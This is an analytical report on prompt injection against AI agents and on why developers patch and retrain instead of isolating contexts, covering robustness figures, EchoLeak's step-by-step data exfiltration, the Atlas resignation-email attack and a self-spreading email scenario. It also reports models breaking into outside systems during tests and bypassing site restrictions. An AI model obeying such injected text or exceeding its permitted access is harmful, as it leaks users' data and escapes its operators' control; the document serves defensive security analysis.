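Before the agent sends an email or pays for a hotel, the host can show the user what the agent is about to do and ask them to confirm it. This defence doesn't depend on recognising an attack. It works best when the action is rare and a mistake is easy to see, such as a payment to an unknown company.

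Asking the user for approval works less well when requests are frequent. Suppose a host shows the user 20 approval requests a day, and one in 5,000 comes from an attacker. The user would see a malicious request about once every 250 days, after approving thousands of harmless ones. People in that position learn to click "allow", as Seip and colleagues warned. The user may also lack the information to judge a request. The approval dialog for sending a file to a travel agency looks the same whether the agency or an attacker requested the file.

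Confirmations also protect only the steps that require them. In the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which Cross dates to mid-2025, hidden text in an email caused the assistant to leak confidential data while working in the background, without the user clicking on anything. A host could require confirmation for every web request or file access, but users would then be even less likely to read the dialogs carefully.

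### What the laboratories measure

Laboratories publish their own test results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The table combines figures that VentureBeat, SuperAlign, Digital Applied (2026), *Prompt Injection Robustness*, Cross and Bao took from cards published in 2026. The GPT-6 results are 100% minus the published robustness scores.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded |
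|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Using a computer through its screen | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Same test | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Same test, with extra safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding tasks | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
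| Claude Mythos Preview | 19 scenarios from Gray Swan, a security company | 1 | 0.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Injections in outside content | – | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Injections in outside content | – | 4.20% |

An adaptive attacker changes its approach in response to the defence, so it is harder to resist than a fixed list of attacks. The setting in which the model is used matters at least as much. After 200 attempts, attacks on Opus 4.6 had succeeded in most cases when it used a computer through the screen, but never in the coding test. Developers who know only a model's best score therefore can't tell how safe it would be in their own product.

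Comparing results from different cards is risky. Opus 4.8 seems worse at coding than the older Opus 4.6, but Anthropic may have used a harder test. OpenAI wrote in July that its latest models had reached the top of the commonly used robustness tests, so labs need harder ones to measure further progress.

Comparisons within a single test are more reliable, and they show large improvements. On Gray Swan's 19 scenarios, a single attack attempt succeeded about 18% of the time against Opus 4.6 and 0.1% of the time against Mythos Preview, where the success rate stayed close to zero even after 100 attempts. In the coding test, the success rate was about four-fifths lower against Fable 5 than against Opus 4.8.

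OpenAI's highest score, 99.99% for GPT-6 Sol, comes from tests of the instruction hierarchy, in which a lower-ranking message, such as the user's, conflicts with the system's instructions. Luna scored 99.79% on the same tests. Both models scored lower when the instruction arrived in outside content, which is the usual danger for an agent that reads email. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in the previous generation.

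Bao reports that OpenAI used GPT-Red both to test the GPT-6 models and to strengthen them. The tests may therefore overstate how well the models would resist an attacker with different methods, though most criminals lack an attack model as capable as GPT-Red. The scores are from October, and in November OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers a newer generation of models.

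The improvement hasn't been steady either. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concludes that Mythos 5 and its safeguards blocked prompt injections less well than before, and finds comparable setbacks in the documentation for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5, achieved the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark. On coding and computer-use tests, however, it scored between its predecessors, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. In September, Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on an external test of injections in outside content. Robustness has clearly improved over a year, but a new model can still be weaker in a particular product than the one it replaces.

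### Why a 1% success rate matters

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% after ten attempts, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300. An attacker may only need to send another email or post another comment on a web page to try again. To keep the chance below 1% after 100 attempts, a model would have to stop about 99.99% of them. GPT-6 Sol reached that level on the instruction hierarchy test, but not for outside content.

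Real attempts are not independent. Some tasks are easy to attack and others are nearly impossible, so an attacker who fails once is more likely to fail again. In the test of Opus 4.6, it took 200 attempts to reach a 79% chance of at least one success. Eight would have been enough if each attempt had succeeded independently 17.8% of the time.

The 63% is therefore an upper limit for an attacker who keeps trying without learning from failed attempts. At the other extreme, if a model always failed in 1% of situations and never in the rest, 100 attempts in the same situation would be no more likely to succeed than one. An attacker who learns from each failed attempt could exceed 63%.

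This also makes it important to know what a published percentage measures. If Fable 5's 0.41% is the share of single attempts that succeeded, an attacker who makes 200 independent attempts has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of 200 attempts succeeded, Fable 5 is much safer than that.

Independence matters less to an attacker who doesn't care which user falls victim. If someone sends the same email to 10,000 people whose agents each have a 1% chance of obeying it, an average of 100 people will fall victim, whether or not the failures are independent. The attacker can also test the email on their own copy of the agent first and send it only once it works.

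Low success rates for attacks are acceptable elsewhere because the defender can limit the number of attempts. A stranger has a 0.01% chance of guessing a four-digit PIN on each try, and the bank blocks the card after a few mistakes. An email provider can block a sender, but the attacker can use another address. But each failed attempt may reveal the attack. Even a filter that catches half of a large campaign gives the provider examples it can use to warn users and train the next model.

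### When attackers adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get around a model's safety rules). For most of these defences, the developers had reported attack success rates near zero in tests that used fixed attacks. When Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

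The 12 defences included trained models, filters, text markers and MELON. All relied on a model resisting or recognising hostile text, and none kept that text away from the model that chose the actions. The study is therefore strong evidence against trusting the original tests of a defence, but weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, because laboratories now use adaptive attacks in training and testing.

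Later results are mixed. The low rates for Mythos Preview and Fable 5 suggest that adaptive testing makes models much harder to attack. But in November 2026 the security company PromptArmor reported successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* uses long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, and uses ordinary code to check whether the attacker achieved a goal such as stealing data. PromptArmor has an interest in finding such attacks because it sells protection against them, but a successful attack still shows that the model is vulnerable.

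Realistic tasks may be harder to defend partly because the hostile text looks like part of the work, as it did when Seip and colleagues mixed it with information the agent needed.

### Whether anyone can solve the problem

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. SQL injection is an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent it by sending the command and the user's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it processes instructions and data as one sequence of tokens. The centre therefore advises developers to limit the damage a successful attack could do.

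The companies that sell agents largely agree. In December 2025 OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and said it was unlikely ever to be fully solved. A month earlier, Anthropic had reduced the success rate of attacks on its browser agent to about 1%, and said this was still a meaningful risk. Models have improved in the year or so since, but better scores don't remove the reason for these warnings.

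People who expect training to be enough don't need it to stop every attack. People hand work to human assistants who sometimes fall for phishing, and banks accept some fraud because preventing all of it would cost more. On this view, an agent is safe enough when the expected loss from attacks is lower than the value lost to isolation. If successful attacks become ten times rarer each year while following a checklist continues to make agents less useful by the same amount, most users will eventually be better off without isolation. The loss of usefulness is certain and affects ordinary work every day, while many users may never face a competent attacker.

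Others want a boundary because its protection doesn't depend on how often the model makes mistakes. If a context has no tool for sending email, an attacker who injects instructions there cannot make the model send any, however many times they try. Engineers can also check a boundary's code and fix faults in it, whereas nobody can infer from a trained model's weights that it will resist the next attack, even if it has resisted a million. These advantages matter most when a single successful attack would be disastrous, as with a company's payment system, or when an attacker is willing to spend months on one target.

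But this guarantee doesn't cover false values, and AgentSys provides only part of it in order to stay useful. So developers often choose between two imperfect defences, one of which also makes the agent less useful.

The disagreement is about how quickly the average loss falls and how much weight to give the worst case. Training and confirmations may already be enough for hotel searches and shopping lists. An attack success rate of a few percent is much too high for an agent that reads strangers' emails and can also transfer money, and even 0.1% might be too high. The case for partial isolation is strongest for this kind of agent, since the host could isolate only the tasks that combine untrusted text with dangerous tools.

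### How far the comparison with Spectre goes

The compiler defences against Spectre and the defences against prompt injection both leave the secret within reach of the attacker's code or text and try to block each way of getting at it. New variants of Spectre got around the compiler changes, and adaptive attackers got around published defences against prompt injection. Both kinds of defence can also get worse by accident. A compiler improvement once undid some of Chrome's protection, and training a model to code better may make it easier to mislead on a computer screen.

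After that, the comparison fails, because the weakness behind Spectre stayed in the processors, whereas model developers have made injections much less successful within a year and can give all their users a new model at once. Wen and colleagues argue that better instruction-following also makes models more susceptible to injected instructions. But the results on Gray Swan's scenarios suggest that training can more than offset this, since Mythos Preview was more capable than Opus 4.6 and much harder to attack.

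Isolation let Google drop its compiler defences and regain some speed. Training a model to resist injections causes no comparable slowdown when the model runs, so an agent developer who adopts isolation would gain little by dropping the training. The developer would probably keep both, because a model working in a context that can't send email could still be misled by a hotel's description.

Agent developers therefore have a defence that takes fewer resources than isolation and works better each year, whereas browser makers in 2018 had several such defences that were reaching their limits. If a provider can stop a successful attack on an agent by training the next model, the attack is more like one of the 94 ordinary browser bugs than like Spectre. To have the same effect as Spectre, an attack would have to keep working against several generations of models trained to resist it.

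## Which events could lead agent developers to accept isolation

Nobody has yet shown an attack on agents that survives several rounds of retraining. Researchers have shown many attacks that worked until the developer responded. Those responses are the best evidence of what a more serious attack might change. Developers can patch the route an attack used, or they can change the architecture to limit what the model can read or do, whatever route an attacker takes. So far they have mostly patched, though several have also shipped partial isolation since late 2025.

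### EchoLeak and Microsoft's response

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the first known prompt injection that could extract confidential data from an AI product in commercial use. Aim Security built it in January 2025 to demonstrate a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The attack got past a different safeguard at each step.

1. The attacker emails an employee. The text reads like a request to that person, so Microsoft's injection filter lets it through.
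2. The employee later asks Copilot about something confidential. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal files, follows the hidden instructions and writes the secret into a web address in its answer. Microsoft's software removes ordinary links from answers but misses a less common way of writing them.
3. The address is marked as an image, so the employee's program tries to load it without a click.
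4. The program loads images only from approved sites. One of these is a Microsoft Teams service that fetches other addresses on request, and it delivers the secret to the attacker.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before its disclosure in June, and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Copilot now strips the unusual links and embedded images from incoming text. Reddy and Gujral also mention reports of an option to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages in some contexts, which would be a small step towards splitting by source. In July, Microsoft (2025) described a layered defence of detection tools, user consent and fixed rules against known ways of sending data out. Such rules would stop a repeat of EchoLeak, but not necessarily an attack that sent data out by a new route.

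About a year later, Microsoft offered an experimental change of architecture. *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) introduces FIDES, an addition to Microsoft's toolkit for building agents. FIDES gives each piece of data one label for whether an outsider could have influenced it and another for how private it is. Ordinary code combines the labels and checks them before each tool call. Suppose a public bug report contains instructions to read a file of passwords and post the contents as a comment. The model may read the file, but FIDES then blocks the comment because the context contains private data and the comment would be public. By default, FIDES also keeps outside text from the main model and passes it to a second model, as CaMeL does.

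Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a more detailed label that lists who may read each item. If a reply draws on items A and B, its permitted readers are R(A) ∩ R(B), the people allowed to read both. Suppose Alex's assistant uses a sales preview from Priya to answer a question from Marco. The reply's permitted readers are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the assistant can't send it to Marco on its own, which prevents a leak even though nobody is attacking.

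Developers have to turn FIDES on, and if they forget to label a tool, FIDES treats its data as trusted and public. GitHub's command-line coding agent has a similar experimental option that covers only some tools. Microsoft doesn't present either as a response to EchoLeak. Microsoft's main example is a demonstration from about a year earlier, in which a public GitHub issue made an agent reveal a private repository.

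### Findings in AI browsers and apps

OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025. Researchers soon showed that a few words hidden in a Google Doc could manipulate Atlas's agent (Fortune, 2025). Brave, a rival browser maker that had disclosed a flaw in Perplexity's Comet, warned that all AI browsers were vulnerable.

OpenAI then trained a model to attack Atlas. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one resulting attack. A user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, but the agent finds a planted email in the inbox and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI retrained the agent's model and strengthened the safeguards around it, but did not describe any separation between reading mail and sending it.

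Some security flaws can be fixed without isolation. In July 2026, Manifold Security showed that any other browser extension could take control of Claude for Chrome. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that Claude's extension started built-in tasks when the user clicked, but never checked that the click was real. Another extension could forge a click with six lines of code and make Claude read the user's Gmail. Anthropic could fix this by checking clicks, much as Google fixed ordinary renderer bugs.

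Wang and colleagues found two undocumented settings that let any app inside ChatGPT add a message that is hidden from the user and that the model treats as a system instruction. With one such message, an app could redirect a later hotel search from Tokyo to Osaka. OpenAI had not removed the settings when Wang and colleagues wrote their paper. Removing them would only reduce the problem, because the apps would still share context.

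### Anthropic's break with the live web

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. The incidents did not involve prompt injection, but the most drastic response of the year followed them. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case and says the models had been told they were in a simulation. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents as serious.

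Anthropic temporarily paused some training and security tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company also added a classifier that blocks a tool call before it runs if the call attempts to escape a test environment.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported less serious behaviour on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Claude had submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, and had worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic still cut live web access for its internal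 evaluations.

Cutting the connection changes the architecture, since a model cannot submit a form on a site it cannot reach. But it separates the model from the outside world without separating sources from one another, and separating sources would have done little to stop a model that exceeded its task without any hostile text. Anthropic's customers also lost no features. The episode is therefore good evidence that a developer will isolate quickly when doing so burdens only its own staff, but weak evidence about what a developer would do to a product.

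### The partial isolation that developers ship

Three forms of partial isolation in agent products resemble Chrome's on Android, though they cost users more.

| Product | Introduced | Who gets it | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged-out mode in Atlas | October 2025 | Users who choose it | Tasks that need an account |
| Origin limits for Chrome's agent | December 2025 | Everyone who uses the agent | Access to sites judged irrelevant to the task |
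| Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT | February 2026 for organisations, June for individuals | Users or administrators who choose it | The live web, agent mode and several other features |
| Site Isolation on Android | 2019 | Automatic after login on most phones | About 3–5% more memory |

Google's origin limits come closest to Site Isolation. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes two lists for each task, one of origins the agent may only read and one of those where it may also click and type. A gating function that is not exposed to untrusted web content decides which origins to add. A separate model receives only a description of each proposed action and can veto it. Parker warns that without such limits, a compromised agent could get around Site Isolation.

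The mail site, the shared document and the travel service are all relevant to the trip booking, so the agent would still read their text in one context. The line about passport scans could mislead the agent into trying to email a scan, though it could not upload one to an unrelated site. Chrome is meant to ask the user before the agent sends a message. The first version also tracked only the origins where the agent could act. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) still presented the limits to business customers as an extension of Site Isolation, but did not mention whether Google had added the read-only list.

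Google announced these limits while the agent was still in preview, and Parker cites the general threat of prompt injection rather than a particular incident. Likewise, OpenAI included logged-out mode when it launched Atlas, so attacks on Atlas cannot have prompted that mode. According to the launch material Willison quotes, the agent in this mode uses no existing cookies and logs in to accounts only with the user's approval. Futurism adds that Atlas's agent cannot read or write ChatGPT's memories or use saved passwords.

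OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode about two months after it published the resignation example, but *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) doesn't name an incident as the reason. It describes the mode as "not necessary for most users" and meant mainly for people such as executives and security teams. In this mode, ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages, so it can't send a secret out by requesting an attacker's address.

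OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* lists what remains exposed: the mode leaves memory unchanged, doesn't affect OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and still lets organisations allow chosen apps. A hostile instruction in an uploaded file can also still make an answer wrong. The mode therefore blocks many of the ways data can leave a shared context, but it doesn't split that context. OpenAI also plans to remove its "Elevated Risk" labels from features once its other safeguards are good enough, so it doesn't treat every current restriction as permanent.

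Chrome on Android protects the sites a user logs in to and leaves them fully usable. Atlas's logged-out mode protects such accounts by keeping the agent out of them, so the agent can't do the tasks where protection matters most. Lockdown Mode is more like Android's Advanced Protection, since both set stricter limits for people at unusual risk. No agent product yet separates valuable accounts automatically while letting the agent combine their data as freely as before.

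### Which conditions hold at the end of 2026

Spectre led browser developers to accept isolation because five conditions held. Only one of them, a credible demonstration of an attack, clearly holds for agent developers. EchoLeak worked on a product that thousands of businesses used, and OpenAI itself found the resignation attack.

Developers can block particular attacks even though they can't patch the general weakness. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak without customers having to do anything, and OpenAI gave every Atlas user a retrained model.

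Whether defences less burdensome than isolation have failed is still in dispute. Microsoft argues that security can't depend solely on defences that work only most of the time, but attack success rates have fallen sharply.

A replacement is closer than it was a year ago. Chrome's origin limits are in use, and FIDES is available to developers, although it is experimental and needs careful labelling. But no developer has a finished general assistant that splits its context by source, so none could turn on this separation for everyone as Google could with Site Isolation. The drawbacks of isolation are already tolerable for narrow tasks, such as sorting bug reports, but not for an agent that has to deal with whatever is in an inbox.

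### A self-spreading attack or a large loss

An injected email could tell an agent to forward the same email to the user's contacts, whose agents would then do the same. Suppose each affected agent sends it to k people, a share v of them have an agent that reads mail and can send it, and each such agent obeys with probability p. The average number of new victims per victim is

R = k × v × p

With 50 contacts, a share of 20% and a 1% chance of obeying (p), each victim leads to an average of 0.1 new victims (R), so the attack dies out. It spreads only if p exceeds 10%. If p is 20%, R is 2, and one victim leads to about 1,000 new ones in the tenth round. The attack could spread faster than average success rates indicate, because the attacker can test the message before sending it.

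The survey by Jing and colleagues covers laboratory studies in which one compromised agent passed malicious instructions to others. Denying contexts that read mail access to the tool that sends it would stop the spread completely. But an outbreak would also die out under weaker defences if each compromised agent compromised fewer than one other on average. Email providers could delete the message, and developers could require confirmation before sending or retrain the model. An outbreak would probably lead to emergency limits on sending mail before it led to separate contexts.

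A large financial loss would affect the developer's decision more directly. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, show how such a loss could begin. In their test, an attacker sent a bank customer €0.02 with hidden instructions in the payment description. When the customer asked the bank's assistant about recent transactions, it delivered a convincing phishing message. The account comes from a company that sells protection against such attacks, and no customer lost money in the test.

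Most known uses of injection outside tests are less harmful. Microsoft found more than 50 hidden prompts from 31 companies that told assistants to remember a company as a trusted source or recommend it first. None of the incidents described here involved a large theft that investigators traced to an injection. But criminals are now building injection tools aimed at agents, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026), so serious losses may follow.

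Tracing such an attack would be difficult. EchoLeak looked to its victim like a broken image, and the attacker's email told Copilot not to mention the email. In the bank example, the customer might be blamed for falling for the phishing message.

Even a clear loss might not justify isolating everything. Suppose full isolation costs each of ten million users $2 a month in extra effort, or $240 million a year. Preventing one $50 million theft a year would not justify that cost. If isolating only payments took 2% of the extra effort, it would cost $4.8 million a year, far less than the theft it prevented. A large loss is therefore a plausible reason to isolate payments, but a poor reason to isolate every context.

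### Proof that training cannot work

A proof that training cannot remove the weakness would resemble the V8 team's conclusion about Spectre variant 4. Developers could no longer hope that the next model would fix the problem, and customers might stop believing promises that it would.

OpenAI accepts that nobody is likely to solve prompt injection completely, and it responded by training its models harder to resist attacks. A mathematical proof that the problem cannot be solved would therefore add little. An attack that survived retraining at several companies would be more likely to persuade developers to accept isolation. PromptArmor's attacks on models from every leading provider are partial evidence of this kind, but they do not show whether an attack would still work after retraining.

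### Laws, customers and insurers

A law or court ruling could make developers pay for harm their agents cause by following injected instructions. Isolation would then save developers money even if users disliked it. There is little evidence for this so far, since in the accounts above no developer gives a new legal duty as the reason for a change. Google and Mozilla also gave security reasons, not legal ones, for isolating sites.

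Courts and regulators tend to require reasonable precautions rather than a particular design. A developer could point to its training, filters and confirmation requests, and argue that the user approved a disputed payment. A legal duty would lead developers to accept isolation only if it made them liable despite that approval, or if isolation had become normal practice elsewhere in the industry.

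The influence of large customers is more visible. OpenAI offered Lockdown Mode to organisations four months before individuals, much as Google let company administrators choose Site Isolation before making it the default. Microsoft advises organisations to assume that some injections will succeed and to keep untrusted data from influencing important decisions. A bank could require such protection in its contract with an agent developer, and the developer could later offer it to everyone.

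An agent developer might keep isolation as a separate product for businesses. Companies accept restrictions because their administrators can choose which apps and actions each employee needs, while private users have nobody to do this for them. Insurers could also push developers toward isolation by refusing to cover agents that combine untrusted text with payment tools, but this is conjecture.

### Cheaper isolation without an event

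Developers might adopt isolation even without a disaster if its drawbacks became small enough. Stronger models lose less performance under CaMeL, which suggests that this drawback is shrinking. FIDES needs only a short configuration once a developer has labelled the tools. Hiding long outside texts from the main model reduces the number of tokens it uses, although calls to the second model use some tokens too.

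Isolation could also make agents more useful by letting them interrupt users less often. Microsoft argues that reliable labels let an agent act alone when the data and the action are compatible, and ask the user only when they conflict. Chrome benefited in a similar way when Site Isolation let Google restore precise clocks. The prospect of a more useful agent gives developers a commercial reason to adopt isolation, even if training improves.

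But almost everything in an inbox comes from outside. Once an untrusted item enters the main context, FIDES treats the rest of the run as untrusted unless the developer removes that item, so the interruptions could soon return. Cheaper computing wouldn't help with tasks such as the travel checklist either.

### Four years of public attacks

Researchers described prompt injection in 2022, and four years later most agents still mix content from different sources. Years of warnings have not changed this, so one more event might not either.

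Developers delayed partly because, for most of this period, they had seen no serious attack on a widely used product and had no working design to replace the shared context. In 2022, most language models could only produce text, so a successful injection usually led to a bad answer. Reddy and Gujral write that people considered such attacks largely theoretical until EchoLeak. CaMeL, which provides such a design, appeared only in 2025.

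Agent developers have had both since 2025, and have still relied mainly on patches, retraining and optional modes. This is strong evidence that another demonstration of the same kind would not lead them to accept isolation. It is weaker evidence that a large loss, a contract requirement or a sharp fall in the cost of isolation would also fail, because these would change who pays or how much. Developers may also be working on isolation without having made it the default, as Google did for years with Site Isolation.
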